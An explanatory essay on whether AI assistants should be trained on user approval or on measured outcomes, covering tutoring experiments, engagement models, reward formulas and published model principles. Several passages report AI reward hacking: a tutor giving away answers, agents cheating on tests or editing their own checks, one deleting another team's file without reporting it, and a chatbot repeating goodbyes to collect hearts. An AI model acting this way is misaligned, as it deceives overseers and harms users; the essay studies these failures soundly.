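Developers can train a tutoring model on an outcome by rewarding it when the student gets the next answer right. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) collected several possible replies, from human tutors and language models, for each point in a set of maths tutoring conversations. A second model predicted how likely the student was to answer correctly after each reply, and GPT-4o graded the teaching quality of each reply. The study weighted the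 two scores equally and trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

The predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% with the trained tutor, compared with 49% with GPT-4o and 45% with the human tutors. GPT-4o graded the trained tutor's teaching about as highly as its own (9.37 against 9.40 out of 10).

But the 65% came from the same prediction model that had selected the training examples, so the tutor may have learned to produce what that model scores highly as well as what helps students. Given one correct and one incorrect student answer, the model assigns the higher probability to the correct one 76% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful, but training could still exploit the model's errors. The predictions also concern simulated students, because GPT-3.5 simulated the students in the conversations. Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their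 most significant limitation.

A correct next answer is also a short-term result, and a tutor can get one by asking an easy question. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, scored whole conversations instead. Their tutor, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, discussed a maths problem with a simulated student for up to 16 turns. The student then tried the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts became the reward for the entire conversation. The tutor could therefore be rewarded for an early question that helped the student succeed much later.

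With that reward alone, the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points over a conversation, compared with 11.3 points before the tutor's training. The tutor achieved this by giving away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3%. The student still had access to the conversation during the final test, so it could copy the answer.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues then subtracted a penalty when AI judges found that the tutor had leaked the answer or taught badly. The table shows how the results changed with the size of the penalty.

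| Size of penalty | Rise in student's success rate | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Even a moderate penalty removed most of the leaks and kept most of the improvement. The uneven figures between 0.75 and 1.0 suggest that individual training runs vary quite a bit.

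None of this shows that a real student would learn more. A better test would be to have students solve a new problem without the tutor, as in the exam in Bastani and colleagues' school experiment. Simulated students cannot easily replace real ones in that test, because a language model doesn't miss out on practice by copying an answer the way a child does.

Developers of deployed products can record real users' return visits far more easily than they can measure whether those users benefit. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a production system in which a model predicts a user's later actions. The reward is the total value of those actions, and leaving counts as zero. The reward covers more than the user's immediate reaction, but its stated objective is retention, and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also did well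 on retention.

### How a model can pass a check without doing the task

The tutor that gave away answers met a measured outcome in a way its developers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. It can happen because a check covers only part of what the developer wants. For example, a program that stores the answers to 10 test inputs passes those tests but fails on every other input.

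Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is another example. Its reward was a computed check rather than an opinion, but the check covered only the two easiest tests. A program's full set of tests, 34 on average, is harder to cheat, so a developer who trains on outcomes has to ask how much of the task each check covers.

Hard tasks make the problem worse. The reweighting that Shapira and colleagues analysed for ratings applies to any reward, so training favours whatever already scores well. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem honestly in 0.1% of attempts, cheats successfully in 1% and fails in the rest. The check cannot distinguish cheating from an honest solution, so both score 1, while failure scores 0. At an optimisation pressure of β = 5, the trained model would cheat in about 57% of attempts and solve the problem honestly in about 6%, because cheating was more common before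 training.

A check is a poor signal when the model can change the score without doing the work, for example by editing its own tests. Immediate ratings have the same problem when an assistant can change the rater's forecast without changing the outcome, for example by inventing a television's resolution.

### Cheating rates in current models

Current models still cheat, some of them often. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

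Cheating in this test includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have recorded a success.

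The other rates are spread across this range. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Models from the same developer can also differ greatly. Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

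These rates don't show which training methods cause cheating, because the test compares only finished models, which differ in ability, training data and the mix of rewards their developers used. The low rates do show that a capable agent doesn't have to cheat often on tasks like these.

How often a model cheats also depends on its circumstances, so its rate in one set of scenarios may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a team of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated afterwards.

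Detection is another source of uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to search records of agents' reasoning and actions for cheating. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Efroni instead builds known loopholes into the tasks, so a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable for those loopholes, but an agent may also find others that nobody planted.

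## Arguments for serving preference and for serving outcomes

Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment shows how customers fare when a developer trains on different kinds of ratings, but not which result the developer should want. A developer who knew exactly how much customer satisfaction would fall if an assistant gave more useful answers would still have to decide whether to accept that loss.

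### Arguments for serving preference

People are entitled to set their own goals. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is a reason to argue with him or persuade him, but not to compel him. A user who asks for finished code doesn't have to explain why she isn't learning to program. If a developer trains the assistant to teach her anyway, it replaces her goal with its own.

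Balepur and colleagues, who are firm critics of training on preferences, accept part of this argument. They concede that optimising for helpfulness alone risks a paternalistic "eat your veggies" effect, and suggest adapting helpful responses to the user's taste. But someone who takes Mill seriously would want users to choose what help they get, as well as how it is presented.

The usual reply is that a user who is told her favourite plan is slow can still follow it. This answers Mill as long as the assistant will still do what she asks after warning her. It works less well if training has made the assistant unwilling to give the kind of answer she prefers at all, because then the developer has already made the choice for her.

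Satisfaction is also part of what makes help good. If two assistants produce the same result, the more pleasant one is better, and ISO includes satisfaction in its definition of usability for much the same reason. Few defenders of outcomes would deny this, but they object to using satisfaction as a stand-in for effectiveness, which it predicts poorly.

Ratings can also record faults that an outcome measure misses. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding caveats or small disagreements when the right answer is simply yes or no. He wonders whether training against sycophancy is one cause. A program that checked only the final answer would give full marks to a correct reply with a pointless caveat, while an irritated reader would mark it down. Horn's post is one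 user's impression, but developers could easily introduce this kind of fault by rewarding candour. However, readers may also mark an answer down because it contains an unwelcome truth, so the developer still has to find out why a rating was low.

A more practical argument is that people abandon assistants they dislike. Suppose one tutor would raise a student's exam mark by 10 points, but only 40% of students keep using it. Another raises marks by 6 points and keeps 80%. Averaged over everyone who started, the first adds 4 points and the second 4.8, so the less effective tutor does more good overall. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's experiment supports this concern, since people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them accepting wrong suggestions.

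But this is an argument about outcomes, so it supports keeping approval high enough that people stay, but not raising it further if that worsens results. Better help also doesn't always lower approval. In Liang and colleagues' study, people gave the two shopping assistants nearly identical immediate ratings, although one served them much better.

The last argument for serving preference is about power. A developer that scores an AI tutor on exam marks decides, on behalf of students it has never met, that marks matter more than free evenings. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says it writes the rules for its models, sets boundaries and trains the models to respect them, while users direct the work within those limits. Ratings at least give users some influence over how the models behave there.

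Ratings give people less influence than they appear to, because the developer still chooses whom to ask, what to ask and when. Liang and colleagues greatly changed their assistants' behaviour just by moving the question to after the purchase. Public consultation might be a better check. OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with those of a model that applied the company's published rules, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. However, the company had earlier trained that model on human preference data, which it says probably influenced how the model read the rules. Agreeing with rules that a company has already written also gives people less control than helping to write them.

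### Arguments for serving outcomes

Most people ask for help because they want to get something done. The customer in the shopping experiment wanted a television with 8K resolution, and a reassuring conversation could not replace that. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update applies the same reasoning to OpenAI, describing a shift from helping customers to pleasing them immediately.

Some requests, such as a chat about a film, have no purpose beyond the conversation itself, so a developer who insisted on a measurable benefit would have to make one up.

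People also misjudge what will help them. Planorama's users tried to pick the plan that would help them, but did barely better than guessing. Balepur and colleagues don't blame them, since it is hard to judge a plan without carrying it out.

Other judges are not much better than users at picking the helpful plan. GPT-4o did so slightly more often than users did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that third parties who are not doing the task may judge with less bias, but GPT-4o's advantage was too small to establish that. The evidence that users misjudge is therefore a reason to measure what happens to them, but it does not justify a developer in merely replacing the user's guess with its own.

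The third argument is about regret, which was far more common with the assistant trained on immediate ratings in Liang and colleagues' human study. This argument has an advantage over the other two because the user herself judges whether her purchase was a mistake.

Regret is still imperfect evidence. People may regret a sensible gamble because it turned out badly. They can also fail to regret real mistakes, like the Claude users who approved of conversations that had left them with false beliefs. A developer who relied on regret alone would therefore penalise some good advice and fail to penalise some of the worst advice.

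### When choices don't show what people want

Economists often infer preferences from behaviour, assuming that people want what they keep choosing. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why this can fail. In their example, a party guest finishes a bowl of crisps almost without noticing, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may want more, or may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

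Their model applies this to someone scrolling through posts or videos. The user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. After each item, the impulsive side goes straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the deliberate side decides whether to stay. With probability q, the deliberate side still wants more after each item. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still take up time.

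Let v be the average value of an item she still wants, and W the value of what she could have done with the time instead. If she uses the platform at all, then on average

items consumed = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

net benefit = (v - W)/(1 - q) - W × p/(1 - p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wanted, and the second covers the items she consumed after she'd had enough. The table gives invented examples with v = 2 and W = 1.

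| Probability of wanting more (q) | Probability of moving on by impulse (p) | Items consumed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 (a visit would average 21.5) | 0 (a visit would cost her 1.5) |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 21 | 19 |

As the content becomes harder to resist, the user's sessions lengthen from 11 items to 19 while her benefit falls from 9 to 1. If it becomes slightly harder still, her deliberate side foresees a loss and she stays away altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of a platform's heaviest users quit "cold turkey". But in the last row, sessions are long because the user wants more of the content, and she benefits greatly. A company that measured only session length would see 19 items in one case and 21 in the other, and could not tell that the second user was far better off.

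The platform in this model aims only to make users happy, but fails because it treats their behaviour as their preference. The same could happen to an assistant's developer. Conversations may get longer because each answer ends with a tempting offer to continue (the reason in the third row) or because the assistant can now help with harder problems (the reason in the last row). OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update counted return visits, which are ambiguous in the same way.

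Kleinberg and colleagues recommend learning which content is like crisps and which is like salad, and relying less on engagement for the crisps rather than banning them. Even a small amount of data beyond behaviour can help with this. People also differ, and some guests can't resist nuts while others have no trouble with them.

Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the deliberate side's preferences are the person's actual ones, and much depends on this assumption. In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) are more doubtful that anyone can identify "true preferences". They agree that engagement is a poor measure of what people need, but a better one is hard to define because people's preferences change with context and conflict over time. They present the problem as a fictional dialogue in which executives at a technology company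 that aims to help people live the life they really want try to settle on a metric for their product.

It is reasonable to doubt that people's deliberate plans are a better guide to what they want than their behavior. Someone who plans to work every evening and keeps meeting friends instead may be weak-willed, or may have made a plan that didn't suit her. Trusting the plan is safest when the person sides with it herself, for example by deleting her account or asking an assistant to stop her from procrastinating.

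### Standards for the assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should stop treating preferences as the basic target. A ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. Some values may also be impossible to compare on one scale, in which case no single score represents them. The standard theory of rational choice covers how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are acceptable.

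"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the role negotiate those standards. People already judge professionals this way. A client can choose her accountant and tell him what she wants to achieve, but a tax return isn't good just because she is pleased with it. Role standards can also protect people who are affected by an AI's answers but never rate them, such as a user's business partner.

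This approach explains well why a tutor shouldn't hand over the solution and a coding tool should. But a general assistant may be both within five minutes, and has to work out which role the user wants. Negotiation also doesn't remove the worry about power, because someone has to decide who takes part and what happens when they disagree.

### Goals and ways of reaching them

Separating goals from means makes much of the disagreement easier to handle. A user has authority over her goals, because wanting something is what makes it her goal. She has less authority over which answer will achieve them, since she can be wrong about whether a plan will work.

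Mill similarly thought that if a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, pulling him back doesn't really violate his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, Mill would warn him and let him decide. An assistant almost always has time to warn the user, so Mill's reasoning rarely justifies acting without a warning.

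On this view, there was nothing paternalistic about giving Planorama's users the plan that worked, since speed and accuracy were what they were after.

Real requests often mix goals and means. The means can be tiring, boring or embarrassing for the user, and only she can say how much she minds.

### A tax calculation

Suppose a woman asks an assistant how much tax she owes and mistakenly says she can deduct $5,000 for working at home. If her tax rate is 20%, accepting the deduction lowers the calculated bill by $1,000, and she may well prefer that answer. But she wants to file a correct return without paying more than she has to, so the lower figure doesn't meet her goal, even if she never learns it is wrong.

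Here a developer should train on the measured outcome, because the law determines the answer and the user's approval adds almost no information. But some decisions are still hers. She may want a rough estimate in ten seconds instead of an exact figure in ten minutes. If the rules are unclear about an expense, she can decide whether to claim it and risk a dispute, as long as the assistant has described the risk correctly.

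### Feedback on a poem

A man asks for comments on a poem he has written. A list of metrical faults may be useless to him if he will read it to his mother tonight for her birthday. If he plans to send it to a magazine, praise could make him miss a chance to improve it. He might word the request the same way in both cases, so the assistant has to ask about his goal or infer it from what else he has said.

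Even when developers know the user's goal, they still need a good way to measure the outcome. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that helpfulness is hard to define in subjective tasks, and propose asking experts to judge it. An editor, for example, could judge whether the comments improved the poem. Magazine acceptances would be a worse measure because they are rare and depend on much besides the feedback. But even experienced editors disagree about poems, and a man who writes for pleasure has no special reason to defer to their taste.

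Some feedback serves neither preference nor outcomes. Papadatos and Freedman tested whether comments on a poem changed when the user said he liked or disliked it. Comments that merely repeat his opinion don't help him predict how other readers will react, so developers can train against that behaviour without deciding what makes a good poem. They have less reason to reward harshness, particularly since Naveed and Fain found no clear difference in quality between emails people revised with candid assistants and emails they revised with flattering ones.

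### Advice about a quarrel

A woman has argued with her sister and wants to know whether she was right. She might want comfort, a way to make peace or an honest opinion, and she may not have decided which. All of these are legitimate things to want, including comfort, which seems to have drawn many people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment to the agreeable chatbot.

Agreement seems common in such conversations. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes an Anthropic analysis that found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

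The argument from autonomy is weaker here than in the other two cases because the answer also affects the sister. She didn't write the prompt, doesn't rate the answer and may have a different account of what happened. The user's right to run her own life doesn't entitle her to a one-sided account of the sister's behaviour.

Outcomes are no easier to use. A developer might measure whether the sisters are still speaking a month later, but some relationships are better ended, and an assistant trained on that would push people to apologise to relatives who mistreat them. Whether to make peace is her decision, but the assistant can help her decide well by pointing out what she may have overlooked, such as how her message would have sounded to her sister.

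This case also shows a limit of the distinction, because the advice can change the goal. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreeable replies left people less willing to make amends than critical ones did. If the woman starts out hoping for peace and ends up wanting to win, an assistant that then helps her win has served a preference it helped to create. Her later approval is therefore weak evidence in the assistant's favour. The goal she stated before the conversation is better evidence, though people can also change their minds for good reasons while talking something through.

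### OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that describe how they want their models to handle such conflicts. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* stated that the company wanted to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or time on site. OpenAI released a new version of the Spec in October, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values behind it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Within OpenAI's boundaries, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is.

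"Ordinarily" allows exceptions, and the new Spec gives some guidance on them, which *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. According to the Spec, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its abilities where people need them most, but a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency and risks paternalism. GPT should therefore consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. For example, GPT can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

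This is close to Mill's advice about the uncertain bridge, and Mowshowitz reads it as telling the AI to warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it. He also argues that many of the Spec's new examples teach little about hard cases, because the right answer is obvious for several reasons.

The update also separates style from substance. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed style rules, and that style should now adapt to what people prefer. Users can ask the model to argue from a particular point of view, but the model should not assume they want this just because it thinks they would like to hear that view. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

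*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It wants people to return to Claude because it does them good, as a trusted friend does, rather than out of compulsion, as they might to an app designed to hold their attention. It also treats both flattery and moralising as failures of care, and tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives.

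Askell and colleagues consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. Claude should act differently if the person has said she wants to improve her skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, they want Claude to give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

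Both companies thus refer to what a person would think on reflection, which the model can only predict. The Spec is more explicit about the danger of acting on that prediction. Under either document, the assistant would probably start by offering the student with an exam in two weeks a hint and explaining why, since she has said she wants to pass unaided. If she understands the explanation and still asks for the full solution, the Spec's warning against deciding for her favours giving it.

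## Ways to combine satisfaction and outcomes in one reward

Training requires a score for each answer, which published principles do not provide. A developer who wants an assistant to be both liked and useful must either combine satisfaction and outcomes in a formula or find one signal that reflects both.

An invented example shows how the options differ. Some users ask about their tax and mistakenly believe they can claim a certain deduction. An agreeable answer accepts the deduction, and a corrective answer explains why it doesn't apply. Satisfaction is the average immediate rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, and the outcome is the share of users who then file a correct return.

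| Answer | Satisfaction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Corrective | 0.7 | 0.8 |

### A weighted sum

The simplest design gives satisfaction a weight w between 0 and 1, and gives the outcome the rest:

reward = w × satisfaction + (1 - w) × outcome

The agreeable answer scores 0.3 + 0.6w and the corrective one 0.8 - 0.1w, where w is the weight on satisfaction, so the agreeable answer scores higher only if w is above about 0.71. With equal weights, the agreeable answer scores 0.60 and the corrective one 0.75.

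That threshold depends on the scales. If the developer leaves the ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, the same two answers get 4.6 and 3.8, so the satisfaction gap is 0.8 instead of 0.2. The agreeable answer then gets the higher reward at any satisfaction weight above about 0.38, including equal weights.

The developer needs both scores for every answer in training, which in practice means predicting them. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, worked out the best weights for recommender systems, which rank posts or videos by a weighted sum of predicted clicks, likes and so on. If nobody is gaming the system, the best weight for each signal is proportional to

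(average lead of the better item on that signal) / (variance of the prediction errors)

A faithful signal should therefore sometimes get less weight than a less faithful one that is easier to predict. Suppose the better answer leads by 0.5 on outcomes, with an error variance of 0.25, and by 0.1 on satisfaction ratings, with an error variance of 0.01. The ratios of lead to error variance are 2 and 10, so satisfaction gets 83% of the weight. These weights work best for typical pairs of answers, but 83% is above the 71% threshold for the tax question, so the agreeable answer gets the higher reward there.

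Poorly chosen weights can cause harm. Milli and colleagues recount that Facebook once weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. The company's internal evidence linked the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation and low-quality content.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested weighted rewards on real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained three versions of a Llama model, each with a weight of 0.7 on a reward model for helpfulness and 0.3 on one for safety. A third reward model, which predicted whether a user would react to a message with a heart, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so each answer got only one score and the weights balanced the three kinds of training.

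In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. Hearts are rare, so a 28% rise is an increase from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and the version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

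The helpfulness score came from a model of annotators' preferences, so the experiment traded off two kinds of approval and did not measure what users achieved.

### Counting the people who leave

Satisfaction also affects how many people go on using the assistant. A developer can count this directly by multiplying instead of adding:

total benefit = share who keep using the assistant × outcome

If 90% of users keep using the agreeable assistant, its total benefit is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The corrective assistant's total is 0.8 times the share of users who stay, so it does more good if more than about 34% stay. An A/B test can measure retention, but the developer still has to measure outcomes.

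This calculation counts no benefit for people who leave. If they all switch to a rival that accepts the deduction, 30% of them will still file correctly, and the corrective assistant does more good as long as anyone stays with it. The calculation also assumes that the people who stay benefit as much as the average user. If the people who leave are mainly those whose mistakes needed correcting, 0.8 overstates what the corrective assistant achieves.

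### A minimum for one and the best of the other

A developer can also look for the best outcome that keeps satisfaction above some minimum:

maximise: average outcome - (1/β) × KL

subject to: average satisfaction ≥ minimum

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes a design of this type, drawing on Herbert Simon's idea that people often seek the best result on their main goal and settle for good enough on the rest.

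If average satisfaction must be at least 0.6, the corrective answer meets the minimum and is the best choice. If the minimum is 0.8, the corrective answer falls short, and the model does best by giving the corrective and flattering answers half the time each, for an average satisfaction of 0.8 and an average outcome of 0.55. Because the minimum applies to an average, the model can meet it by flattering half its users.

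The solution has the same form as ordinary RLHF:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × (outcome + λ × satisfaction)) / Z

Here λ is zero if the model meets the minimum anyway, and otherwise just large enough to make it do so. Setting a minimum is therefore the same as using a weighted sum and letting the algorithm find the weight. If the starting model gives the two tax answers equally often, a minimum of 0.8 requires λ = 2.5, which puts a weight of 2.5/3.5 on satisfaction, the same 0.71 as before. A developer can justify a level of satisfaction more easily than a weight, for example by finding the level below which many users leave.

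*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* chose a minimum for harmlessness in a similar way. Among answers scoring at least -12 on a scale from -36 to 0, GPT-4 judged over 90% harmless. The method applies its limits while the model writes, without further training. With helpfulness as the goal, it beat the best earlier method by 22.3% in GPT-4's comparisons. Real users did not judge the answers.

A reward can also set a minimum for outcomes and maximize satisfaction among the answers that meet it. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should stop a model from saying goodbye for no reason. In the tax example, requiring an outcome of at least 0.7 from every answer rules out the agreeable one, however much people like it. But outcomes above the minimum add nothing to the reward, so an answer that leads 95% of users to file correctly would score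 lower than a slightly better-liked one that leads 71% to do so.

### Ratings collected later

With hindsight ratings, the developer doesn't need a weight, because users weigh the pleasantness of the answer against its results themselves:

reward = rating given after the user has seen the result

The developer has to contact users again, link each rating to the right answer, and hear from people who don't normally leave ratings.

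Suppose users who discover that the deduction was wrong lower their rating of the agreeable answer from 0.9 to 0.3, while the others still give it 0.9. The corrective answer stays at 0.7. Its average hindsight rating is then higher than the agreeable answer's only if more than a third of the users who got the agreeable answer discover the mistake, which could take years with tax.

Liang and colleagues trained on simulated ratings, so their results don't show how well training would work with real users' ratings, which would arrive late and sometimes not at all.

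### Predicting slow outcomes from early signals

When outcomes take too long to appear, a developer can try to predict them. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early results into one prediction of a later outcome. For example, a school system that has only test scores so far could use them to predict whether smaller classes will raise graduation rates.

The method uses two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment and records who was in a smaller class and their test scores, but not whether they graduated. The second covers other students and records test scores and graduation, but not class size. Researchers use the second set to calculate

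index = expected outcome, given the early results and the person's background

They then compare the average index of students in small and large classes. If the relationship is linear, this is the same as multiplying the effect on each test score by that score's regression coefficient and adding the results.

The method depends on three assumptions:

- Assignment to the two groups is as good as random, once researchers account for people's backgrounds. An A/B test ensures this.
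- The treatment affects the outcome only through the early results that researchers measured (surrogacy).
- The early results predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data (comparability).

Immediate ratings alone would probably fail the second condition. Suppose past records for the tax assistant give

expected outcome = 0.2 + 0.5 × satisfaction

The agreeable answer then gets 0.65 and the corrective one 0.55, which is the wrong order. The answers also change what users know about the deduction, and the rating does not capture that. Now suppose the developer adds a one-question quiz after the conversation, which 20% of users pass after the agreeable answer and 90% after the corrective one. If the records then give

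expected outcome = 0.1 + 0.1 × satisfaction + 0.6 × quiz result

the predictions are 0.31 and 0.71, close to the real outcomes. Athey and colleagues likewise recommend using several early results, since one measure is easier to improve without improving the outcome. A clickbait advert raises clicks but not purchases, for example, and adding the time people spend on the website would reveal some of the difference.

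In a test on a job training programme in California, the index estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years from the first six quarters of results. The estimate was close to the measured effect, and its standard errors were 35% smaller, equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many participants.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked the method on 200 A/B tests at Netflix. Conclusions based on 14 days of data agreed with those from day 63 about 95% of the time. But the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the later results would have supported launching. Companies interviewed for *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) expected simple predictions of this kind to do worse for rare events, new products and radical changes, and a newly trained assistant may well be a radical change.

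Developers can also measure the real outcome for a small random sample and use it to correct the predictions for everyone else. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) describes the general approach, which in its simplest form is

corrected average = average prediction for everyone + average (outcome - prediction) in the sample

For the agreeable answer, the prediction from ratings alone was 0.65. If the outcome in the sample is 0.3, the correction is -0.35 and the corrected average is 0.3. For the corrective answer, the correction is +0.25, which raises the average from 0.55 to 0.8. The method therefore ranks the two answers correctly even though the original predictions were misleading.

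*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that using only the accurately measured cases avoids bias but can waste information in the rest. How much information ratings add depends on their correlation r with outcomes. Unlimited ratings, weighted in the best way, reduce the number of measured outcomes a developer needs by a fraction r². That reduction is only about 3% at the correlation of .164 that Hornbæk and Law found between satisfaction and effectiveness, and 26% at the .51 that Sauro and Lewis found for ratings given straight after a task. Ratings may therefore add very little, and measured outcomes are hard to collect. Balepur and colleagues, for example, had only about seven attempts per plan.

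The correction applies to averages, so it can show which version of an assistant did better. But training requires a score for each new answer, so the developer still has to rely on individual predictions.

### Why fitted weights can fail in training

Reward predictions that are accurate for a model's current answers can be badly wrong for the answers it gives after training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows this with a simple example in which a small share of the starting model's answers are bad, but the predicted reward mistakenly favours them.

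Suppose 3% of answers are bad, with a true score of -1 and a predicted score of 1, while all the others score 0 on both. The average error is only 0.06, so the predictions look accurate. But at an optimisation pressure of β = 5, training multiplies the weight of each bad answer by 148. Bad answers then make up 82% of the total, and the average error rises to 1.64. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds more generally that the loss from using an imperfect reward grows with the reward's error and with optimisation pressure.

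The same thing can happen to the weights in a surrogate index. In past data, people may have liked answers mostly because they were useful. Training can produce answers that people like for other reasons, and then the old relationship between ratings and outcomes no longer holds. This violates what Athey and colleagues call comparability.

Meta's experiment shows how this could happen. Han and colleagues chose hearts as the training signal partly because new users who gave them more often were more likely to be active a week or two later. Across 10 versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly optimised for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts. Training on that score increased hearts, but users gave some of them in response to needless goodbyes, which are unlikely to make users return. Han and colleagues did not report whether retention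 rose.

Milli and colleagues also model what happens when two content producers manipulate the signals. Users are no worse off, because both producers put in the same effort and the effects cancel out. Users don't have this protection when an AI model is trained, because its misleading answers compete against its own honest ones.

One remedy is to look for the errors that training would exploit. In a controlled sycophancy experiment, *How to post-train on a surrogate* drew answers from a distribution designed to cover what training might favour. Collecting a label for every possible answer took about 450 draws from this distribution, compared with more than 14,000 from the starting model. Developers can also keep the optimisation pressure moderate and measure new outcomes as the model changes.

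### Rewarding the part that is easy to count

Even an accurate outcome measure can cause harm if it covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why with the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers divide their effort between basic skills, which the tests measure, and things like curiosity and creative thinking, which they don't. A bonus for test scores makes time spent on basic skills more valuable to teachers, so they spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

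If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus for each unit of effort on basic skills is

bonus = B1 - B2 × k

where B1 is the value of another unit of effort on basic skills, B2 is the value of another unit on everything else, and k is how much effort the first takes from the second. For example, if B1 is 1, B2 is 2 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is zero, even though basic skills are valuable and the test measures them perfectly. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, k is negative and the bonus should be larger.

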